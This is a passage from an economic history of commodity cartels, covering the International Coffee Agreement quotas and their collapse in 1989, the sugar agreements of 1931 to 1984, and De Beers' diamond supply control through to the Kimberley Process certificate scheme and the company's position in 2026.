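Fifty-eight countries negotiated the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, and governments signed new versions in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Each exporter's basic quota depended on its past share of world exports, not its expected production (Foli 1995, *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*). Brazil's basic quota was 18 million bags of 60 kilograms, almost 40 per cent of the total, and Colombia's was 6 million.

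Every year the members estimated how much coffee the importing countries would need and gave each exporter its percentage of that amount. Revising the basic quotas required two thirds of the exporters' votes and two thirds of the importers' votes. The voting lists in Pichop and Kemegue's *International Coffee Agreement* (2005) show that Brazil had 346 of the exporters' 1,000 votes and the United States had 400 of the importers' 1,000, so either country could block a revision alone.

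Coffee bound for a member country needed a certificate of origin. The importing country checked it and sent the details to the International Coffee Organization, which kept a running count of each exporter's shipments. The United States blocked coffee that exceeded the quotas. *Fighting Communism Supporting Collusion* (Galiani, Paz y Miño and Torrens, 2024) cites 1965 congressional testimony that the certificates made violations quick and easy to detect. Coffee buyers could count the bags as they arrived, whereas OPEC's sources have to estimate exports by following tankers.

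This greatly reduced the reward for cheating. In the example of the four producers, a cheat sells its extra output at the same price as everyone else. A coffee exporter that exceeded its quota could not openly sell the excess in the countries that paid the high price. Importing members had also agreed to buy from member exporters, so a producer outside the agreement gained less from the higher price than Brazil did in tin. (Diamond-importing countries later adopted certificates too, for a different purpose.)

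### Why the United States agreed

In 1960 the United States bought more than half of the world's coffee exports. Its government had long opposed lasting commodity agreements, but coffee prices had been falling since 1958, and the Cuban revolution of 1959 made poverty in Latin America look dangerous. Colombia still earned 71 per cent of its export income from coffee in 1971. President Kennedy said in September 1962 that without an agreement, the situation in the producing countries would threaten the security of the whole hemisphere. When a congressman complained in 1965 that the agreement created a cartel, the State Department's Thomas Mann asked whether the United States should let these countries suffer and "take a chance that they would stay on our side of the curtain".

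Galiani and colleagues used a formal model to explain why Washington might prefer a cartel to foreign aid, which would have been a more direct way to help. American taxpayers bear the whole cost of American aid, and allies are tempted to leave it to them. A higher coffee price also takes money from drinkers in Europe and elsewhere. Since the United States bought about half of the imports, each dollar that reached the producers cost Americans roughly 50 cents, plus whatever they lost by drinking less coffee. Voters also disliked aid, but they were unlikely to notice that they were providing it through the price of coffee. But a higher price was a badly targeted form of help, because every exporting member could benefit, even Cuba, which had a basic quota of 200,000 bags.

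Large American coffee roasters supported the agreement even though it raised the price of beans. Galiani and colleagues take their explanation from *Open-Economy Politics*, by the political scientist Robert Bates. The large roasters dominated the National Coffee Association, which Congress relied on for information about the trade. In return for their support, exporters gave them discounts under long-term contracts, while smaller roasters paid the full price. Foli gives a simpler motive, that importers feared turmoil in the producing countries would interrupt their supplies. The two motives are compatible, but only the discounts explain why large roasters would have gained more than small ones.

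### Coffee for non-members

The quotas limited how much coffee exporters could sell to member countries, but not how much they could sell to countries outside the agreement. Between 1981 and 1988, Indonesian coffee cost members an average of 109 cents a pound and non-members 56 cents, according to figures that Pichop and Kemegue take from the economist Mary Bohman. Part of the gap arose because exporters sold non-members the coffee they couldn't sell to members, which pushed the non-member price down.

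A trader who bought at the lower price and resold in a member country could make 53 cents a pound before costs, or about $70 a bag. Coffee resold this way became known as "tourist coffee". To get it past customs, the trader had to forge a certificate or use one issued for other beans. The certificates made smuggling harder, but they also helped maintain the price gap that made it profitable.

Swings in the harvest added to the surplus. The members had stopped using quotas in the early 1970s, when American support for higher prices weakened. In July 1975 a frost destroyed or severely damaged 1.5 billion of Brazil's 2.9 billion coffee trees, and the price soared. Brazil spent $1 billion on replanting, and Colombia planted another 200,000 hectares. A new tree takes three to five years to bear fruit, so much of this coffee reached the market around 1980, shortly before the years covered by the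 Indonesian figures. Picking costs little compared with clearing land and planting, so growers keep harvesting when the price is low, and even a sale at 56 cents could be worth making.

The quotas also matched demand for different types of coffee less and less well. Most robusta came from Africa, most dry-processed arabica from Brazil, and the milder washed arabicas from Colombia and Central America. Drinkers in member countries increasingly wanted the milder beans, but quotas followed past exports, so the countries that grew them could not ship enough to meet this demand. They had to sell the rest to non-members at a discount. American roasters could therefore see non-members paying much less for the beans that the roasters wanted.

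### The breakdown of July 1989

The 1983 agreement was due to expire in 1989, and members could not agree on the next one. The United States had complained for years that exporters charged members artificially high prices and sold to non-members for less. It became more dissatisfied when several large exporters decided in December 1986, while the quotas were suspended, to limit their shipments.

Bohman and Jarvis (1990), in *The International Coffee Agreement*, attribute the breakdown to the dispute over cheap sales to non-members. Reformers proposed extending quotas to those sales, but Bohman and Jarvis calculated that many exporters would lose unless they received a large share of the new quotas. A country with a small basic quota and a large surplus depended on the non-member market, while one with a generous quota could more easily give it up.

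Exporters also disagreed about their shares of the member market. Pichop and Kemegue report that Brazil, Indonesia and Ivory Coast had growing stocks and wanted larger quotas, while Colombia preferred to keep the existing system. Galiani and colleagues identify the main difficulty as how to adjust the quotas to Brazil's declining share of the market. These accounts of Brazil's position are hard to reconcile fully, though a country with unsold stocks would have had good reason to resist a cut. The members abandoned the quotas on 4 July 1989.

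Galiani and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to the end of the Cold War, which removed the American government's reason to pay more for coffee. But the Berlin Wall did not fall until November, four months after the quotas ended, and American complaints about the agreement were already several years old. A declining fear of communism may have made officials less willing to tolerate the agreement's faults, but it better explains why they did not revive it afterwards. In 1993 exporters offered to ban cut-price sales to non-members, which met one of the main American complaints, but the talks still failed. Some observers warned that low coffee prices would lead farmers to grow coca, the raw material for cocaine, but this did not persuade Washington either.

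The roasters had also stopped supporting the agreement. By 1992 the National Coffee Association, which had once lobbied Congress for it, was advising the American government that free trade served the industry best. President Collor de Mello of Brazil abolished the state coffee institute in 1990, which removed one of the agreement's main beneficiaries.

### How much the quotas raised the price

Coffee prices fell 40 per cent after the suspension, according to the World Bank's *Set up to fail*, and in 1992 they reached their lowest level in twenty years. This fall could overstate the effect of the quotas, because exporters were also selling off stocks. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, therefore estimated what coffee would have cost if each exporting country had chosen its own output without an agreement (the Cournot outcome). He found that the agreement raised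 the price by 75 per cent between 1965 and 1989 and transferred about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporting countries.

Removing a 75 per cent increase lowers the price by 43 per cent, which is close to the fall the World Bank reports. Igami attributes four fifths of the price decline after 1989 to the end of the quotas. The estimate depends on his model of how exporters compete, but the actual fall suggests it is about right.

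In a later working paper, also called *The International Coffee Agreement*, Bohman and Jarvis found that the quotas lowered the price paid to growers in most coffee-growing countries. Under an export quota, a country has more coffee than it can sell to members, so growers compete to supply the few buyers with permission to export. Those buyers can pay growers less while charging more abroad. Governments and exporters captured most of what the growers lost.

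This weakens another part of Galiani and colleagues' explanation for American support. They suggest that a higher coffee price was better than aid because the money went directly to landowners, who could organize armed resistance to communists, instead of to corrupt governments. Large landowners who were also exporters may have gained, but in most countries the state or the export trade was better placed to take the money.

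Some of the money went back to the importing countries. Jarvis (2003), in *How Brazil Transferred Billions to Foreign Coffee Importers*, traces one such transfer to rebates on Brazil's export tax. Through these rebates and the roasters' discounts, part of what drinkers paid may have ended up with coffee companies in their own countries.

The end of the quotas therefore hurt governments and licensed exporters most directly, because they lost a gain that depended on controlling exports. The effect on growers was less clear, since competition among exporters could give growers a larger share of the world price, but that price had fallen sharply. Countries that relied on coffee for foreign currency lost whatever share growers received.

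### Did Vietnam break the agreement?

The World Bank says in *New shocks, old tools* that Vietnam's emergence as a major exporter undermined the quotas and led to their collapse in 1989. Weltagrarbericht's *Influence of Trade Regimes and Agreements on AKST* similarly attributes the collapse to the spread of coffee growing into countries without quotas, such as Vietnam and India.

Vietnam was too small in 1989 for this to be the main cause. It had roughly 1 per cent of world coffee exports that year, compared with about 13 per cent in 2000. Stockman's *Causality and Comparative Advantage* also describes Vietnam's share as tiny until the agreement collapsed, after which its production soared and overtook Colombia's. India is a poor example because it already had a quota of 360,000 bags in the 1960s.

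Outside producers as a whole also mattered much less in coffee than in tin. Quill estimates that the coffee quotas covered more than 90 per cent of world production when they were in force. The World Bank's other account, in *Set up to fail*, fits the events of 1989 better. It also mentions new supplies, but says that the quotas were suspended because key producers could not agree on how to divide them.

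Vietnam began expanding its coffee production under the agreement. *The rise and collapse of international supply management*, part of a World Bank book on commodity markets, reports that Vietnam received foreign technical and financial help to develop its coffee industry outside the quotas. Robusta, the main type of coffee Vietnam grows, yields its first crop after three years, so trees planted in the late 1980s would have started bearing around the time the quotas ended or soon after. The new coffee could add to an existing surplus.

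Vietnam's contribution to the price decline of the 1990s is harder to measure. Igami's estimate leaves a fifth of the decline for all other causes combined. Stockman found no evidence that past changes in Vietnamese exports helped to predict the price of coffee, or that past changes in the price helped to predict Vietnamese exports. This is only weak evidence against an effect, because traders can lower the price as soon as they expect a larger crop, before any of it is exported.

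### Producers without buyers

In September 1993 twenty-eight countries that grew nearly 90 per cent of the world's coffee formed the Association of Coffee Producing Countries. They agreed to withhold a percentage of the coffee they had ready for export. Between October 1993 and May 1994 the price rose from less than 70 cents a pound to more than a dollar. Foli thought the plan had corrected serious weaknesses in the earlier agreements but doubted it would keep prices stable in the long run.

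Importing countries had no part in the plan, so their customs officers no longer tried to keep out coffee from members that cheated. Vietnam was not one of the twenty-eight members, and it could now sell to the United States and Europe at the same price as everyone else. Its growth therefore threatened this plan much more than it had threatened the quotas of the 1980s. The plan did not last, and by 2020 the World Bank considered OPEC and its partners the only remaining attempt of this kind.

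Governments signed further coffee agreements in 1994, 2001 and 2007, but none included quotas or a price range to defend. The International Coffee Organization still collects statistics and gives exporting and importing countries a place to consult each other. Exporters still issue certificates of origin, which now help the organization measure the world's coffee trade.

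## Sugar agreements and the world market they could not control

The coffee quotas covered most of the world's production, but the sugar agreements covered only the free market, meaning sugar traded between countries without special price deals. This was about a sixth of the world's output in the late 1970s. Governments managed the other five sixths through their own farm and trade policies, and sold any surplus on the free market. The 1977 agreement, the last with quotas, lapsed in 1984, after the price had fallen to less than half the official minimum.

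### A market for leftovers

Almost any country can grow sugar, from cane in hot climates or beet in cool ones, and most governments have protected their growers. The Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Data and Materials Relating to the International Sugar Stabilization Act* (1979) describes how the United States did this from 1934 to 1974. Each year the agriculture secretary estimated how much sugar Americans would buy at a target price, and the law divided that amount among suppliers. Under the last version of the law, domestic growers got about 62 per cent, the Philippines 10 per cent and other countries the rest. In the 1950s and 1960s raw sugar delivered to New York averaged 6.6 cents a pound, compared with less than 4 cents on the world market, though freight and duty explain part of the difference.

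In 1960 the United States withdrew Cuba's share and gave it to other suppliers. Cuba turned to the Soviet Union and its allies, which by the early 1980s were taking about 4 million tonnes a year under special arrangements. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, charged a levy that raised the price of imports to its own target price. It also bought about 1.3 million tonnes a year at a guaranteed price under the Lomé Convention, a treaty with former colonies. None of this sugar sold at the "world" price, which applied only to the residual market left after protected domestic sales and preferential contracts.

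A small surplus in the protected part of the sugar market can cause a large fall in the free-market price. Suppose the world produces 90 million tonnes, of which 75 million sell at protected prices and 15 million on the free market. A good harvest adds 2 per cent, or 1.5 million tonnes, to the protected part. Consumers there still pay the same price and buy no more, so the extra sugar goes to the free market and increases supply there by 10 per cent. If free-market buyers take only 2 per cent more when the price falls by 10 per cent, the price has to fall by about half. If all 90 million tonnes had sold at a single price, the same surplus would have increased supply by 1.7 per cent and lowered the price by about 8 per cent.

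Actual surpluses were larger than this. Four years of overproduction up to 1978 added nearly as much sugar to world stocks as the free market traded in a year, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

### Agreements from 1931 to 1973

In 1931 Cuba, Java and five European countries agreed to restrict their sugar output. They did so, but Quill reports that other countries quickly replaced the missing sugar, and the members abandoned the agreement in 1935. In 1937 twenty governments, including large importers such as Britain and the United States, signed a wider agreement. It failed to influence the price before the war interrupted it.

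A 1953 agreement set export quotas that importers also helped to enforce, and Brazil and Peru joined in 1956. It had collapsed by 1962, after Cuba committed its sugar to the communist countries. Its 1968 successor had quotas that rose and fell with the price, but members suspended them in 1972 because the price was too high for them to matter. In 1973 members could not agree on a new price range, so they signed an agreement without one.

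No quotas or stocks were therefore in place when the price of raw sugar in New York reached an average of 57 cents a pound in November 1974. By September 1976 it had fallen below 10 cents. The boom had lasting effects on the free market, because the US Congress let its quota law expire at the end of 1974 and American companies built factories to make corn sweetener.

### The rules of 1977

The United Nations' *International Sugar Agreement, 1977* (1977) was meant to keep the free-market price between 11 and 21 cents a pound. It gave each exporter a baseline and tied quotas and stocks to the price.

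| Free-market price (cents a pound) | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Below 11 | Quotas at their minimum, normally 85 per cent of the baseline |
| Falling through 13, 12 and 11.5 | Total quota down 5 per cent at each step |
| Rising through 13, 14 and 14.5 | Total quota up 5 per cent at each step |
| Above 15 | No quotas |
| Rising through 19, 20 and 21 | Exporters release a third of their special stocks at each step |

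The special stocks were to total 2.5 million tonnes. Exporters held them at home, under independent inspection, and received interest-free loans from a fund financed by a small charge on free-market sugar. Unlike the tin agreement, the sugar agreement had no manager who could speculate with borrowed money. An exporter that exceeded its quota had the excess deducted from its next quota, and a repeat offender could lose twice the excess. The voting rules were also less rigid than those for tin or coffee. No country could have more than 300 of the 1,000 votes on its side, too few to block a two-thirds decision alone if everyone voted.

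The agreement had much less control over sugar from non-members. To set the total quota, the members estimated how much the free market would import and subtracted what they expected non-members to sell. For every extra tonne a non-member exported, the members were supposed to export one less. This made them, together, the swing producer, as Saudi Arabia later was in oil. But their quotas could hardly go below 85 per cent of the baselines, so they could not keep this up for long.

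Importing members promised to limit their purchases from non-members to 75 per cent of their mid-1970s average, or 55 per cent when the price was below 11 cents. Cuba's sales to the Soviet Union and seven of its allies did not count towards Cuba's quota, and the Soviet Union could sell 500,000 tonnes a year on the free market. The European Commission's *Negotiations for a New International Sugar Agreement* (1983) adds that countries in the Soviet trading bloc that had not joined the agreement could resell Cuban sugar without limit.

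### Below the range, above it and below it again

Exporters had known that their baselines would depend on past exports, and the European Commission says most of them exported as much as they could in 1976 and 1977 to raise those baselines. The Commission was the executive of the European Community, the one large exporter outside the agreement, so it had a reason to blame the rules, but trade figures support its claim for 1977. Exports to the free market rose from 16.7 million tonnes in 1976 to 21.7 million in 1977, according to Australian figures in *European Communities* (1979), a panel report from GATT, the world trade body, on a complaint against the Community. About a quarter of the increase went to American buyers, who were importing early to avoid a rise in duties.

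The agreement started in January 1978 with quotas at their minimum, but the price stayed below 11 cents until September 1979. Then a poor harvest reduced world production by 4.6 million tonnes, or 5 per cent, in 1980. Quotas no longer applied, and exporters released their special stocks. These came to about 2 million tonnes instead of 2.5 million, partly because the United States' late ratification had delayed the fund that was to finance them. In October 1980 the price averaged more than 40 cents, almost twice the original ceiling.

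The average price in 1980 was three times that of 1979, yet world consumption fell by only about 2 per cent, as one would expect if most consumers were paying protected prices and had little reason to use less.

The members raised their price range to 13–23 cents during the boom. Harvests recovered, and by September 1981 the price was below the new floor. A year later it was less than 6 cents. By the European Commission's count, the price was within the range in only 12 of the agreement's first 60 months.

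Members' quotas for 1982 totalled 16.5 million tonnes, but buyers on the free market needed only 12.1 million from them, so every member could have complied and the group would still have offered 36 per cent too much sugar. The real excess was smaller because nine small or irregular exporters could not fill their quotas. But the eight largest exporters had 86 per cent of the baselines, which would have given them about 14 million tonnes of quota, still well above what buyers needed.

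The baselines were too high partly because of what the Commission calls a mistake in the text, which was probably the fallback formula for revising them. The formula based each exporter's baseline for the fourth and fifth years on its share of members' exports in the previous three years, but exporters could leave out their worst year. When exporters' worst years differ, their remaining shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The formula also ruled out any reduction for exporters that had filled their quotas.

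### The Community's subsidized exports

A British minister told Parliament that the European Community had proposed its terms for joining near the end of the 1977 conference, too late for a full discussion (Hansard, 1977). The Community wanted countries to coordinate their national stocks instead of limiting exports. The Commission later said the Community had stayed out because it considered the agreement ineffective and against the interests of its growers and consumers.

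The Community guaranteed its growers a price that was normally far above the world price. When growers produced more than the Community needed, exporters sold the surplus abroad and received a refund that covered the difference between the two prices. In August 1978, according to Australia's complaint, white sugar sold for $206 a tonne in London and the refund was worth up to $403. If the world price fell by $50, a $50 increase in the refund would leave the exporter no worse off.

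| Period | Community exports to the free market (million tonnes) | Share of the free market (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–75 (yearly average) | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| 1976 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| 1977 | 2.7 | 12.4 |
| 1978 (estimate) | 3.6 | 22.4 |

The Community responded to these Australian figures by saying that its share of all sugar exports, including those under special arrangements, had risen only from 8.8 per cent in 1972 to 9.6 per cent in 1977. It also argued that it had to re-export as much sugar as it imported under the Lomé Convention. But its exports reached 5.3 million tonnes in 1981, or 18 per cent of the world total, and subtracting the Lomé sugar still left 4 million. Cuba exported 7.1 million tonnes and Australia 3 million. More than half of Cuba's exports went to communist countries under special arrangements, so the Community was probably the largest seller on the free market.

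Importers' restrictions mostly changed where this sugar went. In 1978 the United States put a duty of 10.8 cents a pound on Community sugar, which was more than the world price. The Community's white sugar exports to a group of developing and East European countries nearly tripled, from 0.9 million tonnes in 1977 to 2.6 million in 1980. Some of the largest buyers, such as Nigeria and Iran, had not joined the agreement when it came into force. The sugar agreement's members did not control enough of the world's imports to keep excess sugar out of most of the market, as coffee importers could with excess coffee.

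A low price eventually discourages most outside producers, as it did in oil after 1986. But it hardly affected Community beet growers, because the Community guaranteed their price and paid for the guarantee from its budget. The quotas therefore could not stop the largest uncontrolled flow of sugar, which depended on a rich government's domestic policy rather than the world price. The members could only cut their own exports further or persuade the Community to change its policy.

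The Community had a reason to change it, since every fall in the world price made refunds more expensive. In 1981 it introduced a levy of up to 30 per cent to make producers bear more of the cost. But the Community cut its growers' production quotas by less than 2 per cent, according to *The political economy of North-South commodity bargaining* (Mahler, 1984).

### Corn syrup and the American market

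American demand for imported sugar was shrinking at the same time. High-fructose corn syrup cost 20 to 30 per cent less than sugar and worked as well in soft drinks, whose makers were the country's largest industrial users of sugar. Americans consumed 246 million pounds of the syrup in 1972 and about 2.1 billion in 1977.

The Commission calculated that American sugar imports fell by 49 per cent between 1977 and 1982, to 2.7 million tonnes. This exaggerates the decline, because importers had rushed to buy in 1977, and compared with 1978 imports were down 36 per cent. According to Mahler, most observers agreed that corn syrup could expand so much only because the government kept sugar expensive. In May 1982 the United States also put quotas on imported sugar, which added to the surplus on the free market.

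The United States was a member of the agreement, and none of this technically violated it. Developed importers had promised exporting members access to their markets, but only through measures compatible with the importers' own laws.

*Fair trade in tropical crops is possible* (Koning, Calo and Jongeneel, 2004) attributes the agreement's failure to the Community's refusal to reduce its subsidized exports. Mahler also puts most of the blame on the Community, but concedes that the popular view exaggerates by making it the sole culprit. A rough calculation supports both of Mahler's points. The members' quotas for 1982 exceeded what the market needed from them by 4.4 million tonnes. Community exports had grown by about 1.7 million tonnes between 1978 and 1981, and American imports had fallen by about 1.6 million between 1978 and 1982. Without these changes, the excess would have been about three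 quarters smaller. The Community's exports had already grown by 2.3 million tonnes before 1978, so its total contribution was much larger than that of the United States. But the remaining excess and the low prices of 1978 suggest that the baselines would have been too high in any case.

### The end of the quotas

In November 1982 the members decided to negotiate a replacement a year early, largely in the hope of including the Community. The European Commission favoured joining, and pointed out that an agreement among just the Community, India, Australia, Brazil and Cuba would cover almost 70 per cent of international trade. It proposed that the ten largest exporters hold 5 to 6 million tonnes in coordinated stocks, including about 2 million held by the Community. Medium-sized exporters would have export quotas, but the largest, including the Community, would not. If stocks were not enough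 to support the price, the members would decide on further measures, such as planting less.

Stocks of that size might have eased a shortage like the one in 1980, but they could not have absorbed a lasting surplus. World production had exceeded needs by 13 million tonnes over the previous two crop years. The members did not agree on new quotas or special stocks, and the existing ones lapsed in 1984. The International Sugar Organization, which had administered them, continued to monitor the market but could no longer intervene in it.

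## Diamonds: De Beers' single selling channel and the Kimberley Process

The sugar agreements covered about a sixth of the world's sugar output, while De Beers, a South African mining company, was still selling about four fifths of the world's uncut diamonds in the 1980s. It had managed the diamond supply since the 1930s without any treaty, and it stopped doing so in 2000. Since 2003 governments have regulated the trade through the Kimberley Process, a certificate scheme meant to stop rebel armies from selling diamonds. The scheme does not limit how many diamonds anyone mines.

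### How De Beers controlled supply

De Beers controlled the market mainly by buying other producers' diamonds. South Africa mined only about 10 per cent of the world's diamonds by weight in 1987, according to *An Economic Review of the Past Decade in Diamonds* (1988). Australia, Zaire, Botswana and the Soviet Union all mined more. But most of the world's stones went through De Beers' London sales office, the Central Selling Organisation, under exclusive contracts. *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry* says that the office sold all of Russia's exports and the official output of Zaire's main mine and Angola's state company. De Beers also bought stones on the open market through offices in Brazil and most of the African producing countries.

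The sales office sold only to buyers it had chosen. Ten times a year it invited them to London for a "sight", where it offered each buyer a box of stones at a fixed price. The buyer had to take the whole box or none of it. The Northern Miner's *The Power of Peddling* explains that the boxes mixed good and poor stones, so buyers had to take some that would have been hard to sell separately.

When demand fell, De Beers stockpiled stones and bought less from the mines. After a speculative boom collapsed in the early 1980s, the company withheld huge stocks (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The Economist's *Botswana's diamonds*, from April 1982, says that these stocks had doubled within a year. De Beers also cut the price it paid producers and asked them to store stones themselves. Demand eventually recovered. In 1988 its selling office's sales rose by 32 per cent to $4.1 billion, while the average price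 of rough stones rose by 13.5 per cent, which implies that it sold about 16 per cent more diamonds by weight. The stockpile worked much like the tin agreement's buffer stock, but De Beers set its own prices and could change them without a vote.

Such a stockpile pays for itself only if demand grows, as the example of the four producers shows. Suppose they sell 50 units through one office at a price of 70, and an outsider starts to offer 5 more. If the office does nothing, the price falls to 65 and it loses 250. If it buys the 5 units to keep the price at 70, it spends 350. If demand stays the same, it can later sell those units only in place of some of its own, which saves 20 each in production costs, or 100 in all. Buying therefore also loses it 250, plus the cost of interest and storage. If demand grows, the stored units are worth more and buying is the better choice.

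De Beers therefore spent heavily on advertising, including a campaign to sell small Soviet diamonds. The Soviet Union had found large deposits in Siberia in the 1950s and agreed to sell its stones through De Beers, although it officially opposed trade with apartheid South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *Cartel Calls Shots* calls the Soviets "silent partners". Most of their stones were very small, so De Beers had to create a market for them. *The Oppenheimers and De Beers are no more*, a reprint of an article by the journalist Edward Jay Epstein, describes how the company promoted the "eternity ring", set with as many as 25 tiny stones, to older married women. The average weight of diamonds sold fell from 1 carat (a fifth of a gram) in 1939 to 0.28 carats in 1976, almost exactly the average for the Siberian stones.

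De Beers had good reason to advertise diamonds in general, because it sold most of them. With 80 per cent of the market, it received about 80 cents of every extra dollar that a campaign brought to sellers of rough stones. A company with 30 per cent would have received only about 30 cents for the same spending.

### Zaire leaves and comes back

Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, mined more diamonds by weight than any other country in 1981, though most were cheap industrial stones. De Beers had bought all of Zaire's diamonds for 14 years, according to Multinational Monitor's *Ziare* (1981). President Mobutu Sese Seko's government objected to De Beers' 25 per cent take, and in April 1981 he announced that a state agency would sell the country's diamonds. By June the agency had arranged its first sale to European buyers.

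De Beers allegedly responded by flooding the market with the same kind of industrial stones. In March 1983, The Christian Science Monitor's *S. Africa solidifies diamond sway* reported that Zaire had signed a new contract for De Beers to sell all the diamonds from its main mine. Economists often cite the episode as an example of successful punishment.

Zaire returned to De Beers after two years, and De Beers' stockpile and buyers probably helped bring it back, but nobody can say how much of the pressure came from deliberate sales. A year after the break, The Economist found that Zaire was getting more than De Beers' prices for every grade of stone, and that Botswana had begun to question its own contract. De Beers had cut what it paid producers, though, so Zaire could have been beating those prices and still earning less than before. The recession would have hurt a new seller in any case.

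If De Beers did flood the market, diamonds were well suited to that tactic. When Saudi Arabia flooded the oil market in 1986, the price of nearly all its own oil fell too, but diamonds vary so much in value that a seller with a large stock can lower the price of one grade without lowering the others. In 2025, diamonds from the Democratic Republic of the Congo were worth an average of $5 a carat, compared with $93 worldwide, according to the Kimberley Process's *Global Summary*. The country mined 9 per cent of the world's diamonds by weight but only 0.5 per cent by value.

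### Why De Beers gave up the role

In the 1990s more stones bypassed De Beers on their way to market. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian sellers went outside their contract, and the trade magazine JCK quotes Gary Ralfe, a De Beers director, saying that their sales "make a mockery" of the single channel. De Beers had meanwhile cut the quotas it bought from its contracted producers by 15 per cent, so the loyal producers were holding back stones while Russia sold more.

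Argyle, a huge Australian mine with mostly small, low-quality stones, left De Beers' selling channel in 1996. De Beers sharply cut the price of such stones several times, the Mail & Guardian reports, but Argyle did not return. It could sell to India, where by the late 1980s some 450,000 workers were cutting stones as small as a twenty-fifth of a carat into gems. Zaire's industrial stones had no such market in 1981, which may be why price cuts worked better then, if they worked at all.

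Angola was more expensive to deal with because its stones were mainly of gem quality. In one year in the mid-1990s, the country produced roughly $1 billion worth of diamonds, and De Beers had to buy $800 million worth of them on the open market to keep up its prices. New mines were also opening in Canada. The first, Ekati, began production in 1998, and its main owner, the mining company BHP, sold most of the output itself.

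By then De Beers held $4 billion to $5 billion worth of diamonds. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, financing the stockpile would have cost $320 million to $400 million a year, and the outside supply it was meant to offset kept growing.

Competition law made it harder to bring the new producers into the channel. American prosecutors first sued De Beers in 1945 but could not bring a foreign company to court, and De Beers stayed out of their reach by avoiding business in the United States, the largest market for diamond jewellery. Companies such as BHP could not avoid American law in the same way. In 2004 De Beers pleaded guilty to fixing the price of industrial diamonds and paid $10 million. In 2006 the European Commission made binding De Beers' promise to stop buying from Alrosa, the main Russian producer, from 2009. The 2004 and 2006 cases came too late to explain the decision of 2000,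 but they prevented De Beers from rebuilding the channel.

Under the new strategy, De Beers would sell off its stockpile and advertise more. Oil & Gas Journal's *Diamonds and Oil* credited De Beers with making a cartel work for 65 years and predicted that prices would now fall. Spar (2006), in *Markets*, still thought the diamond cartel might be the most successful and longest-lasting in the world. She attributed its members' discipline to more than a century of careful planning and negotiation. But De Beers' share of world sales dropped to roughly 60 per cent around 2000 and 40 per cent a decade later.

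### De Beers in 2026

De Beers does most of its mining in Botswana, Namibia and South Africa. In 2025 these countries together produced 23 per cent of the world's diamonds by weight and 36 per cent by value, so De Beers' share is unlikely to be much higher. The company still cuts output when demand is weak. In the last quarter of 2025 it mined 35 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Gems2Jewellery's *De Beers Declares 35% Fall in Diamond Production*. Its average price still fell, to $97 a carat in the first nine months of 2026, down 37 per cent from $155 a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Botswana, France Sign Natural Diamond Pledge* (2026). The average also depends on which stones the company sold, so it may overstate the fall in prices.

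Analysts mainly blame laboratory-grown diamonds and weak spending on luxuries in China, according to AP's *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*. Factories had already taken over the industrial market, where the share of synthetic stones rose from 10 per cent in 1960 to 50 per cent in 1968 and 90 per cent in 1994. Mined stones kept the jewellery market much longer because factories could not make large, clear stones cheaply. Once they could, control over mines mattered much less. De Beers could hope to support the price by buying up mined stones because each mine has a limited number, but if it bought laboratory-grown diamonds, the factories would make more.

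Mining countries are trying to separate mined and lab-grown stones by name. In November 2026 Botswana and France declared that only a mined stone should count as a "diamond". Advertising might help too, but no company now sells enough mined diamonds to capture most of the benefit. *41st World Diamond Congress Opens in Singapore* (Singla, 2026) reports that Ronnie VanderLinden, president of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, told a congress in July 2026 that the trade "forgot how to create desire".

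Anglo American, the mining group that owns 85 per cent of De Beers, put the company up for sale in 2024. Its preferred buyer is a consortium led by Gareth Penny, who ran De Beers from 2006 to 2010. Anglo would receive $750 million immediately and $250 million later, according to an unnamed source in Canadian Mining Journal's *Botswana chooses Gareth Penny-led group's bid for De Beers*. That would value all of De Beers at about $1.2 billion, compared with almost $13 billion in 2011. Botswana, which owns the other 15 per cent, says its share will double to 30 per cent, and Angola wants 10 per cent. The parties had signed nothing by 20 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *De Beers CEO Acquires 10 Anglo Shares* (2026).

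Namibia may also take a share. The three countries mined 49 per cent of the world's diamonds by value in 2025, so as joint owners of De Beers they could agree to restrict supply more effectively than the company can now. They would still have no control over Russian mines or over factories that make synthetic diamonds.

### A certificate for every parcel

De Beers' purchases on the open market in the 1990s also helped fund rebels. In Angola, many of the stones came from fields held by the rebel movement UNITA, which earned about $3.7 billion from diamonds between 1992 and 1998, according to the campaign group Global Witness. Rebels in Sierra Leone also financed their war with diamonds. Governments, companies and campaigners began talks in the South African town of Kimberley in 2000, and the scheme they designed came into force in January 2003.

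British law reproduces the text of the Kimberley Process as *Annex I Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008). An exporting government puts each shipment of rough diamonds in a tamper-resistant container with a certificate. The importing government checks the certificate and confirms to the exporting authority that the shipment has arrived. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and must publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months.

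According to the Kimberley Process, the scheme has 60 participants representing 86 states, with the European Union counted as one participant. A diamond-mining country that stayed out would lose almost all its legal customers, so hardly any country has a reason to stay out. Barrett recommends this kind of trade restriction against free riding. The statistics can also show when a participant exports more than it could have mined. According to doc.surf's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, the other participants removed the Republic of the Congo in 2004 because it could not prove where its diamonds came from. The country later rejoined, and in 2025 it reported mining only 1,128 carats.

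The Kimberley Process' *Annual Global Summary* (2026) reports exports of 264.1 million carats and imports of 263.6 million for 2025, a difference of 0.2 per cent. The world mined 98.8 million carats that year, so each carat crossed a border more than twice on average. The close match between exports and imports suggests that certified parcels generally arrive, but the totals would also match if smugglers carried stones into a neighbouring country and exported them from there with genuine certificates.

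The declared values match less well. The United Arab Emirates, the largest trading centre, has no mines, but it imported diamonds at an average of $78 a carat and exported them at $104. Traders there sort and resell stones, which can raise their value. But the gap would also appear if exporters in mining countries understated values to avoid tax, and the certificates cannot show which explanation is right.

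Participants in the Kimberley Process can send a review mission to a country they suspect of breaking the rules, but only if that country consents. They decide by consensus, so the suspected country can help block a penalty.

### Marange and the Central African Republic

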